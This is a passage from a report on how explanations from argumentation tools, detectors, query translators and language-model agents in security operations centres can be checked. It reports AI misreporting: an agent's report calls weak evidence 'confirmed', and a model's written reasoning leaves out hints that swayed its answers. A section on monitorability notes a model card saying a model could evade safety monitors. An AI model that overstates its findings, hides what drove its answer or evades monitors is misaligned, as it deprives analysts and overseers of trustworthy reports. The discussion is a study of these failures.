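A single strength also does not show how much is still unknown. Tecuci and colleagues note that most ways of calculating probability measure how strong the available evidence is. They borrow from Baconian probability, which measures how much evidence there is and how many questions remain unanswered. Nobody has yet opened the backup settings or dated the password leak, and either check could undermine the case for theft. The system should therefore report its confidence separately from the probability, much as the American directive on analytic standards requires of human analysts.

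### Arguments that attack each other

Formal argumentation can do without strengths. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung set out its basic form in *On the Acceptability of Arguments* (1995), which represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. For W7, three arguments are enough:

- A: Somebody stole the data.
- B: The scheduled backup explains the transfer, so there was no theft. B attacks A.
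- C: The backup's settings send its files to a different address, so it does not explain the transfer. C attacks B.

(Here A is the argument, not the address.) The program accepts any argument that has no attackers, or whose attackers it has already rejected. It rejects any argument that an accepted argument attacks.

Before anyone opens the settings, the program has only A and B. B attacks A and nothing attacks B, so the program accepts B and rejects A. The analyst then adds C, which attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the program accepts C and rejects B. Only B attacks A, so the program now accepts A.

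New evidence has changed the conclusion twice. The backup defeated the theft argument, and the settings then restored it. Unlike the four rules, the program can use C to explain why it concluded that the transfer was theft rather than a misdirected backup. If the analyst later learns that somebody edited the settings after the transfer, that fact attacks C, and B is accepted again.

The result depends heavily on which arguments attack which. Theft and backup are rival explanations of the same transfer, so an analyst could reasonably say that A also attacks B. The program then has to look for sets of arguments that can be accepted together, meaning that no member attacks another and the set counters every attack on its members. The largest of these sets are called "preferred extensions".

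| Attacks between A and B | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
| Only B attacks A | Accept B, reject A | Accept A and C, reject B |
| A and B attack each other | Either A or B can stand, but not both | Accept A and C, reject B |

The program leaves the question open until C arrives if the attacks are mutual, but if the attack is one-way, it clears W7 because a backup was due that night. Only the direction of an arrow differs, so an analyst has to be able to see and question the arrows.

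An accepted argument may still be false. The program accepts A because every recorded objection has an answer, but perhaps nobody has thought of the right objection. For example, the user may have sent the files to a contractor with a manager's permission.

### Critical questions in CISpaces

CISpaces, a research prototype for intelligence analysts, is designed to draw out such objections. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) describes how analysts use it to map claims, with green links for support and red links for conflict. The software converts the map into formal arguments and shows each preferred extension as a separate hypothesis.

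Analysts can label a link with an argument scheme, which is a common pattern of reasoning with a list of critical questions. In the scheme for expert opinion, for example, a claim is plausibly true because an expert in the subject makes it. Its critical questions include how credible the expert is, whether the claim falls within their field, and whether other experts agree. Other schemes cover reasoning from cause to effect and identifying who carried out an act.

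The demonstration is set in a fictional city, Kish, where people and livestock fall ill and a pumping station explodes. Bacteria in the water may have reacted with chlorine to produce an explosive gas, or a bomb containing toxic chemicals may have poisoned the supply. A charity's laboratory reports toxic bacteria, and CISpaces finds three plausible hypotheses.

If the analyst then asks how credible the laboratory is, CISpaces adds the statement that the laboratory is not an expert source and links this statement to the claim as an attack. The analyst has to find a reason to trust the laboratory, or the claim loses its support. In the example, leaving the question unanswered eliminates two of the three hypotheses. The burden of proof therefore falls on the analyst who wants to use the evidence, which is a sensible defence against confirmation bias. But a hostile or careless colleague could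 also cause good evidence to be rejected just by asking questions.

CISpaces also records provenance, which an analyst can use in an argument. In the Kish case, the claim that the emergency services may be using local water came from a crisis report that turns out to be a year old. Rejecting the claim leaves two hypotheses, one of which no longer explains why people are ill.

The designers left out any way to mark one argument as stronger than another, to keep training short. The Kish example shows the drawback. Ten residents report on their tap water, and the analyst has decided that an average temperature of 20°C or more is evidence of contamination. The average is 21.1°C, which counts for contamination, but the most common colour is clear, which counts against it, so CISpaces treats the result as inconclusive. Most analysts would surely give more weight to the clear water than to a temperature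 1.1 degrees above a threshold that an analyst chose.

The same could happen with W7. The argument that a backup was due would defeat the theft argument as completely as a log showing that the backup had sent those exact files.

### Whether analysts have the time

Before building CISpaces, Toniolo and colleagues talked with five experienced analysts for about three hours. The analysts' main demand was that any new tool save them time.

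Six other analysts, from Britain and the United States, evaluated the finished prototype by watching a ten-minute video and then answering 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions. Most of the median answers were favourable, and the analysts generally agreed that the tool could improve the quality of their work. Of the five aspects of quality they rated, time scored lowest, though still positively. One analyst said that writing out the nodes and building the diagrams would "increase the time required tenfold", and another suggested that the tool might be better for training.

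Toniolo and colleagues conclude that their methods have the potential to improve analysts' performance, but their evaluation measured only opinions. The six analysts didn't use CISpaces on a case, so the study can't show whether it would have made their conclusions more accurate. The tenfold figure is one person's guess after watching a video, but it is a plausible warning because analysts have to write down connections they would normally make in their heads.

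The analysts saw the most promise in long-term analysis and in complex problems that many people work on together. A three-month strategic assessment can accommodate a few days of drawing, particularly if new staff will later need to understand it.

Tier 1 analysts don't have that time, but an expert could build the structure for alerts once and let software fill it in. Tecuci and colleagues did this with an agent that investigates sophisticated intrusions. A security expert showed the agent how to propose and test hypotheses about an alert, and it generalised the example into rules. The researchers then simulated infections with malware from APT1, a hacking group. After training on one program, the agent detected variants of it and, with limited extra training, other malware in the same family.

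The paper reports no error rates for this experiment, and the expert who trained the agent also judged its analyses. The result suggests that a structure taught to the agent can carry over to similar attacks. It doesn't show how often the agent would flag a machine like W7 because of a misdirected backup.

### Adding what the analyst knows in restricted English

Argument C can restore the theft conclusion only if somebody enters it. The person who knows where the backup goes may be a network engineer who has never used an ontology editor. Researchers at IBM and Cardiff University developed Controlled English for such people. It is a restricted form of English that both people and software can read without ambiguity.

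In *Agile development of ontologies through conversation*, Braines, Bhattal and colleagues give the example of a relief worker who needs somewhere to store supplies after a flood. The worker types that they need to identify possible staging areas, but the software can't interpret this. The worker then tells it to create a new concept called "possible staging area". The software shows its interpretation in Controlled English and adds the concept once the worker confirms it.

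When the worker asks for known sites nearby, the software finds seven schools within 10 km. The records don't give building sizes, but the worker reasons that a school with many students probably has a large hall. They type a rule that any school with more than 1,000 students is a possible staging area. The software restates the rule, the worker confirms it, and the software reports three possible staging areas.

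In the same way, the engineer in the W7 case could type that the backup sends its files to a different address, and check the software's restatement before it entered the shared record. This check catches misunderstandings between the person and the software, but not bad reasoning. The relief worker's rule is a guess about halls, and a colleague who receives only the alert about three staging areas might send lorries to a school without a hall. A "why?" query should therefore return the rule, its author and the reason for it.

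The reason can also get lost when data moves between systems. Braines and colleagues could automatically convert the concepts and facts of Controlled English into OWL, but found the rules hard to translate. Another agency might therefore receive the three staging areas without the rule that produced them.

Braines and colleagues report that in early experiments, untrained people could enter basic facts and ask questions, both alone and in online groups. Braines (2024), in *Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion*, later tested a different tool, Cogni-sketch, in which people build a knowledge graph on a visual canvas. Twelve participants used it to analyse open-source material, and they completed the task while working on several parts of it at once. This is better evidence than a video demonstration because the participants used the tool themselves, but completing the task doesn't show that their analysis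 was correct.

### Searching a long argument for weak points

Large arguments are also hard to check, because nobody can spot every weak point in a diagram with hundreds of boxes. Engineers have long had this problem with assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe or secure. A SOC could use an assurance case to argue that its theft detector is reliable enough to act on.

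Many assurance cases use the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which a "goal" is a claim and a "solution" is a reference to evidence for it. Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025), in *OntoGSN*, turned the GSN standard into an ontology with 468 statements in OWL and 58 additional rules. Software can then store an assurance case as a graph and search it. Their sample questions include:

- Which of the lowest-level goals have no evidence?
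- Which items of evidence are in doubt?
- Which items did somebody add more than 180 days ago?
- Which goals does a particular objection affect?

In GSN, an objection is called a "defeater" and can mark part of the argument as in doubt or defeated. Suppose the SOC claims that its detector catches large data thefts, citing a January test. An engineer adds the defeater that the test used only single large transfers, while a thief could send the data in a hundred small pieces. A search can then list the goals that depend on the test.

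The rules also treat a claim as invalid if it relies on an invalid assumption as context. Confirming the assumption doesn't automatically validate the claim, which is right, because the claim can still fail for other reasons.

Momcilovic and colleagues demonstrated the approach on an argument that a language model can withstand malicious prompts. They evaluated the ontology with competency questions, community feedback and established quality checks. These methods can show that the ontology represents the standard well, but not that auditors who use it find more faults. Searching for goals that lack evidence also doesn't test whether the evidence for the other goals is any good.

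### Whether structured analysis improves accuracy

The best-known structured technique in intelligence work is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst marks in a table whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Like CISpaces, it is meant to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible explanation.

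Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested ACH in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). Fifty British intelligence analysts estimated the probabilities of several hypotheses in a task for which the researchers could calculate the correct answers. Half had just been trained in ACH and used it. They were better than the others at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate.

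One possible reason is that analysts trained in the technique didn't follow all of its steps, as Dhami, Belton and Mandel found in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019). Lehner, Adelman and colleagues had earlier tested ACH with 24 participants in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008). The technique reduced confirmation bias only among those with no professional experience of intelligence analysis.

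Argument mapping has produced better results in education. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied university students who spent a 12-week seminar mapping philosophical arguments and getting feedback on their maps. Their scores on logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test rose by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those of a comparison group, which is a large gain. However, students were not randomly assigned to the groups, and a term of practice with feedback is very different from drawing one map for one case. The test also measured how well students understood written arguments, whereas an analyst has to judge whether the evidence is true.

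These results give reason to doubt that imposing a structure will by itself make assessments more accurate. They don't rule out benefits from the newer tools, which do some of the steps for the analyst. The 2018 task also did not include deception or missing reports, which are common in real intelligence work.

Mandel and colleagues got a much larger improvement from simple arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 per cent. An agency could easily do this whenever several analysts can judge the same question independently. But an average contains no reasons for a minister to examine, so the agency would still need a written argument.

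## What counts as a reason when the assessment comes from a learned model?

The systems described so far use rules and arguments that people wrote, so the software can display them when an analyst asks "why?". A learned model has no such rules or arguments to display. Training adjusts thousands or even billions of numbers until the model's output fits the examples, and no single number is a reason that an analyst could accept or dispute. The explanation has to come from another source, and analysts need to know what it describes.

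### Dividing up a detector's score

Suppose a statistical detector scores transfers from 0 to 1. The SOC's transfers score 0.20 on average, and W7's scores 0.91. The detector has three inputs: the volume of the transfer, how rarely the SOC's machines contact the destination, and the hour. A feature attribution divides the difference of 0.71 among them:

| Part of the score | Amount |
|---|---|
| Baseline (the average transfer) | 0.20 |
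| Volume | +0.38 |
| Rare destination | +0.25 |
| Hour | +0.08 |
| W7's score | 0.91 |

Software often calculates these amounts as Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. The program starts with typical values for all the inputs, switches them to W7's actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. The change depends on which inputs have already been switched, so the program averages each input's changes over every possible order.

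These invented scores for each combination produce the amounts above:

| Inputs set to W7's actual values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Volume | 0.50 |
| Destination | 0.35 |
| Hour | 0.25 |
| Volume and destination | 0.80 |
| Volume and hour | 0.56 |
| Destination and hour | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.91 |

Three inputs have six possible orders. Volume comes first in two of them and adds 0.30 each time. It adds 0.45 when it comes second after the destination, and 0.31 when it comes second after the hour. It comes third in the other two orders and adds 0.46 each time. Its average contribution over the six orders is 0.38.

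The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the baseline and the score, but they are easy to misread. The second table shows that a transfer of ordinary size would have scored 0.45, not the 0.53 an analyst might get by subtracting volume's 0.38 from 0.91. To find the score without the large volume, an analyst needs to have the software run that case.

Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample, and two runs may differ slightly. The choice of baseline matters more. A 4 GB transfer is large compared with all the SOC's transfers but might be ordinary compared with other overnight backups, in which case volume would get little of the credit. Both attributions would be correct, so the screen should show the baseline.

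The attribution explains the score, but it can't show whether anybody stole the data. This detector doesn't receive the foreign login, the leaked password or the backup schedule. If a misdirected backup had caused the transfer, the volume, destination and hour would be the same, and so would the attribution. A score of 0.91 can be read as a 91 per cent probability of theft only if someone has checked that about 91 per cent of transfers with that score were thefts.

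An attribution can still help the analyst decide what to check, and it can expose a faulty detector. If most of the score had come from the workstation's name, an engineer would know that training had gone wrong.

### Describing a detector's alerts in an ontology's terms

"Volume +0.38" means little to someone who doesn't know the detector. In *Detection, Explanation and Filtering of Cyber Attacks Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Methods*, Himmelhuber, Dold and colleagues (2022) instead generated descriptions from an ontology. They worked with a small demonstration factory with a conveyor belt, a camera, a controller and several computers. A knowledge graph recorded its equipment, network connections and software activity. A graph neural network, a model that learns from things and the links between them, learned what normal operation looked like and flagged links that seemed unlikely.

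Two further programs then explained the alerts. The first searched the ontology for descriptions that fitted the flagged events but not the normal ones. One type of flagged event was "sniffing", in which a program collects information it doesn't normally use. In one description of sniffing, the program is App4 and the type of data it accesses is not "real" (a number with a decimal point). This description fits an alert in which App4 read a device's hardware revision. The second program looked for the part of the graph that had most influenced the network's output. The researchers measured how much the two results overlapped and called this "fidelity", which corresponds to faithfulness in this report.

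The network raised 105 alerts, of which 41 were false:

| | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 64 | 41 |
| Alerts that fit one of the descriptions | 64 | 14 |
| Alerts that fit a description with some fidelity | 39 | 3 |

Hiding alerts that fitted no description would have removed 66 per cent of the false alerts and no true ones. Requiring some fidelity as well would have removed 93 per cent of the false alerts but also 25 true ones, including 14 of the 18 true alerts about network scans. Himmelhuber and colleagues therefore suggest that analysts may prefer to use fidelity to rank alerts rather than hide them.

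The table also shows that readable descriptions are often unfaithful. For 36 of the 78 alerts that fitted a description, the description had no measured overlap with the part of the graph that drove the output. Those descriptions were true of the events, but by this measure they weren't why the network flagged the events. The measure is uncertain because the second program only estimates which links mattered.

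All these results come from one demonstration system with only 16 descriptions, and the researchers triggered the attacks themselves. A new kind of attack might fit none of the 16, and a filter that requires a description would then hide it. The researchers also didn't test the descriptions on analysts. One description identifies a network scan only as something whose port is 22. An expert may know that these machines normally use port 443 and that port 22 is for remote control, but the description leaves this out, much as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline left out the effect on children's teeth.

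### From a question to a graph query

A language model can help an analyst without judging the case at all, by translating questions for a database. For a knowledge graph, this usually involves five steps:

1. The analyst types a question, such as "Which machines sent at least 1 GB to an unapproved address last night?"
2. The software adds the graph's schema, which lists its classes, relations and properties. It may also add sample questions with their correct queries.
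3. The model writes a query in a language such as SPARQL or Cypher, which the Neo4j graph database uses.
4. The database runs the query and returns the facts that match.
5. The model turns those facts into a sentence.

Some systems omit the last step. *CypherBench* (2024), a set of test questions for such translators, requires the query to produce the final answer by itself.

For the question about unapproved addresses, the model might write:

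```
MATCH (m:Machine)<-[:HAS_SOURCE]-(t:DataTransfer)
      -[:HAS_DESTINATION]->(d:UnapprovedDestination)
WHERE t.volumeInGB >= 1 AND t.timeOfDay = 'night'
RETURN m.name, t.volumeInGB, d.address
```

The first two lines describe a transfer from a machine to an unapproved destination. The third sets the size and time, and the last lists what to return. The database would return W7 and W8, which each sent 4 GB to A.

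The model can't invent a transfer in step 4, because the facts come from the database. Before that step, it can still write a query that doesn't match the question, and afterward it can add a claim to the final sentence, such as that W7 and W8 were "compromised". An analyst who can see the query and the returned facts can catch both mistakes.

### How often the translation is right

*SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which eight systems translated questions into SPARQL. Smeros and colleagues' system, which uses GPT-5.2, won. Its F1 score was 0.72 out of 1 on 50 English questions about DBpedia, a large public knowledge graph, and 0.85 on 50 questions about a company's private graph. The runner-up scored 0.61 and 0.64, and every other entry scored below 0.55.

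The company's graph had no documentation, but it was fairly simple, with 13 classes and 30 properties. The winners also gave their system example questions: 50 from the previous year's contest, and others that a language model had written and the winners had run against the graph. A SOC could similarly save its analysts' questions with corrected queries.

Results for Cypher vary just as much. *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation* (Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with each graph's schema but no examples. Both models scored about 88 out of 100 on two sets of questions, but only 63 to 71 on two others. One of the harder sets concerns a crime-investigation graph, on which GPT-5.5 scored 66 and Claude 71. The scores include partial credit, so the share of completely correct results is probably lower. But some reference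 answers include details that the question didn't ask for, so a good query loses marks.

Cazzaro and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on questions their software generated from each graph. It scored 78 on the crime-investigation graph, higher than both large models. An agency that can't send its data to an outside company could run a model of this size on its own computers.

Their tests excluded questions for which the correct result was empty, so these scores don't show how well the models handle such cases. In a SOC, the right answer is often an empty result, such as "nobody logged in from abroad".

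There is less evidence from security data. Ben Brahim, El Mortaji and colleagues (2026), in *Construction and Natural Language Querying of a Cybersecurity Knowledge Graph*, put 2,000 records of software flaws into Neo4j and tested Neo4j's built-in translator with ten questions. All ten queries were valid, but five needed correction, including all four that asked for counts or rankings. The paper's discussion nonetheless describes counting as a strength of the translator, which the results don't support. Ten questions are too few for a reliable error rate, but counts are a plausible weak point because a query that counts the same vendor twice still returns a believable number.

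The most detailed security test concerns the Kusto Query Language (KQL), which analysts use to search logs in Microsoft's security products. The logs are tables rather than a graph, but the translation problem is much the same. Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models*, had one small model draft each query and a second model correct it. This was their best system on 230 questions:

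| What they checked | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|
| The query follows KQL's grammar | 0.99 |
| Its columns exist in the tables it names | 0.91 |
| It reads the right tables | 0.66 |
| It filters on the right columns | 0.54 |
| It filters for the right values | 0.56 |

The last three scores compare the generated query with a reference query, so they also penalise harmless differences. An extra but correct condition lowers the score as much as a wrong one. A score of 0.54 therefore doesn't mean that 46 per cent of the queries were wrong. But a buyer who sees only "99 per cent valid" would think the queries were much better than they are.

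### A valid query for the wrong question

An example in the same paper shows how hard these mistakes are to spot. Muzammil and colleagues present a query as the answer to "which devices connected to 89.12.55.1 in the last week". The query takes each device's most recent successful connection from the past seven days and keeps the devices whose own address was 89.12.55.1. It therefore finds devices that were using that address instead of devices that connected to it. It would also miss a device that used the address on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. The caption describes the query correctly, but an analyst who received only the list of devices would have no reason to doubt the list.

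The W7 case could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the ontology's builder has now added scheduled jobs, and the analyst asks, "Was a backup due on W7 that night?" The model writes a query for *completed* backups. Nobody recorded whether the backup finished, so the database returns nothing, and the model's answer is that no backup was due. The query runs without an error, but the answer contradicts f4 and removes the main innocent explanation for the transfer.

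Empty results therefore need particular care. The screen could restate the query in words above the result, for example "Backup jobs on W7 that night with status 'completed': none". Fixed templates should produce this restatement, because a language model may change the query's meaning. When Cazzaro and colleagues had a small language model reword template-based descriptions of queries as more natural questions, experts found that it fully preserved the meaning in only 65 per cent of cases.

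### Three answers to "why?"

When a language model also draws the conclusion, a product may offer the analyst three quite different things under the name of an explanation. For W7, they might look like this:

| | Justification | Log of searches | Generated rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | f1, f2 and f5, with rules R1, R3 and R4 | Searched W7's transfers, looked up address A, searched the user's logins | "The foreign login and leaked password point to a stolen account." |
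| What produces it | A reasoner | The software that runs the model's searches | The language model |
| What it establishes | The conclusion follows if the facts and rules are true | These searches ran and returned these results | The model wrote this text |
| What it leaves open | Whether the facts and rules are true | Which results affected the conclusion | Whether the text describes what produced the conclusion |

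A system can combine a language model with a reasoner. The model could propose "probable data theft", and the reasoner could then check whether the SOC's rules entail it. If they do, the analyst has a justification that doesn't depend on trusting the model. That justification supports the conclusion but doesn't explain why the model proposed it.

Some systems produce explanations that resemble one kind but belong to another. *GARNET*, by Gong, Liu and colleagues, uses a language model to trace an attack through a graph of related alerts and explain each step. To shorten the result, the software prompts the model to assess whether the attack path would still be complete without a particular link, and deletes the link if the output is yes. This resembles the deletion method for finding justifications, but the model's output replaces the logical test. If the model wrongly classes a link as unnecessary,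 the analyst will not see that link. Gong and colleagues report that GARNET removed an average of 80 per cent of false alerts in six test scenarios, but that figure measures how well it sorts alerts, and its explanations could still be unfaithful.

The word "faithful" can also mislead a buyer. *PAIEL* (Kaneko, Okada and colleagues) generates explanations of why a single packet of network data set off an alert. It gives the language model the relevant parts of the protocol's specification, which defines what the packet's codes mean, and calls an explanation "faithful" if it agrees with the specification. This should reduce mistakes about the packet. But PAIEL works from the packet and reference material, not from the internal workings of the detector that raised the alert, so its explanation can describe the packet correctly and still be wrong about what triggered the alert.

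### What an agent's log and report contain

An agent is a language model that can run searches and use the results to choose its next step. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes an agent called the SOC AI Companion. They built it while working as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. It runs on the SOC's own computers, records every search, and writes a final report with its verdict, reasoning, evidence and recommendations.

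They publish one investigation in full. The alert concerned a machine that had contacted an outside address, and its label read "SteamCleanup Backdoor ?", with the name of a suspicious domain. The log shows five searches:

| Step | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network logs for the two addresses | Connections between them |
| 2 | VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of many security products | 17 of 95 products flagged the domain, and none flagged the numerical address |
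| 3 | Firewall and other security logs | The machine's internal address |
| 4 | Records of which device had that address | The device's name and hardware number |
| 5 | The staff directory | The device's owner |

The report calls the domain a "confirmed" control server for the malware, says that repeated connections indicate malicious activity, and concludes that the machine is probably compromised. It recommends isolating the machine and blocking the domain and address.

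With the log, an analyst can see where the report goes further than the evidence. Seventeen of 95 products is a reason for suspicion, not confirmation, and the alert's label had a question mark. The first network record in the log is for port 80, which normally carries unencrypted web traffic, while the report mentions only encrypted connections. None of the five searches looked for malware on the machine. An analyst who read only the report would probably think the case was stronger than it is.

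The log can't show how the agent weighed the results. The agent might have reached the same verdict from the alert's label alone and run the other searches because its instructions required them.

In another ticket, an alert warned that a request might be using a function called REVERSE to disguise a SQL injection, an attack that sends database commands to a website. The agent relied on the alert's label and on VirusTotal, called the traffic malicious, and recommended isolating the server. When the analyst told it to check the actual traffic, the request turned out to be for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, and the agent changed its verdict to a probable false alarm.

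The agent's published instructions tell it to inspect the content of web traffic and not to rely too heavily on VirusTotal. Either the researchers added this guidance after the mistake or the agent didn't follow it. A SOC therefore can't treat the instructions as a description of what the agent did.

Banstola and colleagues tested the system on only eight tickets, which they processed themselves. They acknowledge that this limits what the results can show, and present the two cases as evidence that the approach is feasible. The cases can't show how often the agent's reports overstate the evidence.

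### Does written reasoning describe what produced the answer?

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether these steps record how the model reached its answer, researchers ask it the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If adding the hint changes the answer to C, they check whether the written steps mention the hint.

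Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on reasoning models, which are trained to write such steps. The steps rarely referred to the hints that had influenced the models, according to a summary in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026).

How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A SOC that tested a model only with misleading hints could therefore greatly overestimate how often its stated reasoning discloses what influenced its answers in ordinary cases.

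Suppose the ticket for W7 contains a colleague's note that says "Looks like theft to me." The model bases its assessment on the note, but its rationale mentions only the foreign login and the leaked password. The analyst now thinks the colleague and the model reached the same conclusion independently, when the model repeated the colleague's opinion.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for the influence of hints inside the models, in work that *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* also summarises. They used probes, which are small programs that learn to read a model's internal activity. Probes run before a model had written any reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as a second language model that had read all of the reasoning. Probes run after the reasoning did better than that second model, so the text left out information that was present inside the first. The written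 steps may still have affected the answer, because being able to predict a result early doesn't show what caused it.

*Lie to Me* cites a more encouraging comparison, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. The comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which tested whether the models would go along with a user's opinion. None of these experiments involved security alerts, so a SOC can't use them to estimate how often its own system's rationales will be unfaithful. But the experiments do show that a fluent and sensible rationale is weak evidence of faithfulness.

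Developers use software to check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They call the reasoning "monitorable" if the software can determine from it what the model is doing. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's safety overview says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding that comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed them to do so.

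Anthropic (2025) says in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. Rewarding reasoning for looking good could teach a model to write good-looking reasoning whether or not it is faithful. This precaution removes one cause of unfaithful reasoning but doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The card is from late 2025, and Anthropic has released several models since.

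These documents concern the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The model then writes the analyst a separate report, which may leave out even more.

### Three checks an analyst can run

The quickest check is to open the record an explanation cites. In the SteamCleanup case, this would take a minute and show that "confirmed" meant 17 of 95 products. The check also catches citations of records that don't exist or that concern a different machine. It can't reveal a relevant record the explanation omits, such as W7's backup schedule, or show whether the cited record influenced the conclusion.

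The record itself may also be false. Language models now extract facts from written threat reports to build knowledge graphs, and *TACTIC-KG* (2026) warns that the facts they invent can look coherent enough to be hard to detect automatically. To check a fact in such a graph, the analyst needs to open the original report and find the sentence that supports it.

As a second check, the analyst can rerun the query directly on the database, without the language model. If the same facts come back, the model didn't make them up, and the analyst can compare them with the model's wording. The results may differ even if the model made no error, because VirusTotal's counts change and networks reassign addresses, so the log should record when each query ran.

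Rerunning a query doesn't show that the query is correct or that the facts it returns are true. The query for completed backups will return nothing however often the analyst runs it, and a false fact in the graph will come back every time. A better test of the backup query is to run it on a machine that the analyst knows had a backup due. If it returns nothing there either, the query is probably wrong.

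The third check is to remove a fact and ask again. With a rule-based system the result is exact. With the detector, the analyst can replace W7's volume with typical values and see the score fall from 0.91 to 0.45. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the analyst or a program should run the case several times with the fact and several times without it. If the answer is "theft" in nine of ten runs with the leaked password but only three of ten without it, the password probably matters.

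Each run should start a new conversation. When an analyst tells an agent to "ignore the password", the password and the agent's earlier verdict are still in the conversation, and the instruction also signals that the analyst has doubts. The agent was right to reverse its SQL injection verdict, because the request was for an image. But that case can't show whether the agent would also reverse a correct verdict when an analyst questioned it.

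Removing one fact at a time can miss facts that substitute for each other, as W7's foreign login and leaked password do under the four rules. If the model also treats them as substitutes, removing just one won't change its assessment, so the analyst should also try removing both.

A missing fact can mislead the model too. If the analyst deletes the backup schedule, the model may answer as if there was no backup, so it is worth trying a version that says "backup schedule not checked". All these runs test what influences the model's answer, so somebody still has to open the backup settings to find out whether the backup caused the transfer.

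## What do analysts ask for, and do they use the explanations they get?

Checking an explanation takes time, so analysts have to want explanations enough to spend that time. Most research on this relies on asking analysts. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, searched for work on SOCs, explanations and false alarms and found 55 papers with user studies. Of these, 34 used interviews, 9 used questionnaires, and only 7 put participants through a field exercise. Interviews can show what analysts think their tools lack, but people often can't predict what they will do on a busy shift. A few studies have recorded what analysts did, and the results differ from what analysts say they want.

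### What analysts say they want

In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants would accept output from a less accurate AI system if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. They also strongly preferred explanations with context to a dashboard that shows only results.

Whether that willingness is sensible depends on what the explanations do. Suppose one system gives no reasons and is wrong about 10 alerts in 100, while another gives reasons and is wrong about 20. If the reasons help the analyst catch 15 of the second system's mistakes without rejecting any correct conclusions, only 5 mistakes remain, and the second system is better. If the reasons only make every conclusion sound convincing, all 20 mistakes remain. Participants reported what they would accept, and we can't determine from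 that which of these would happen.

Rastogi and colleagues argue that explanations should suit the analyst's role. A Tier 1 analyst may need a short summary of why an alert is probably malicious, while a Tier 3 analyst may need the technical details. They propose a system that adjusts the level of detail to the analyst's tier and the urgency of the alert, and learns from which panels each analyst opens. Learning from those choices risks showing less and less evidence to analysts who habitually skip it.

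In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) had ten SOC analysts assess explanations from SHAP and LIME, two common feature attribution methods. Analysts are well placed to judge whether such explanations are clear and useful for triage, but they can't tell from an attribution alone whether it is faithful to the detector.

More recent interviews show greater concern about over-reliance on AI. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detecting and analysing incidents. They worried that over-reliance would cause SOCs to miss real attacks as they delegated more work to the models.

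Thurner and colleagues may have increased the emphasis on over-reliance by giving every participant a list of five risks to assess, including over-reliance and hallucination (a model making things up). Only seven of the 25 participants were analysts, and the others were mostly engineers and managers. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check a model's output.

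One SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. As with W7, a faithful explanation would not have prevented the false alarms, because the model had no information that the backups were scheduled. So practitioners who ask for "context" may be asking for a system with better information rather than better explanations.

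Their caution hasn't stopped every organisation from using language models. The security chief of one large company told the researchers that the company already used one to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 during their work between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks.

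Analysts asked most often about commands, which were the subject of 31 per cent of queries. Typically, they pasted in an unfamiliar command and asked what it did. Another 22 per cent were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11 per cent concerned code, scripts and search patterns. Analysts therefore mostly wanted to know what something meant or to improve their own text.

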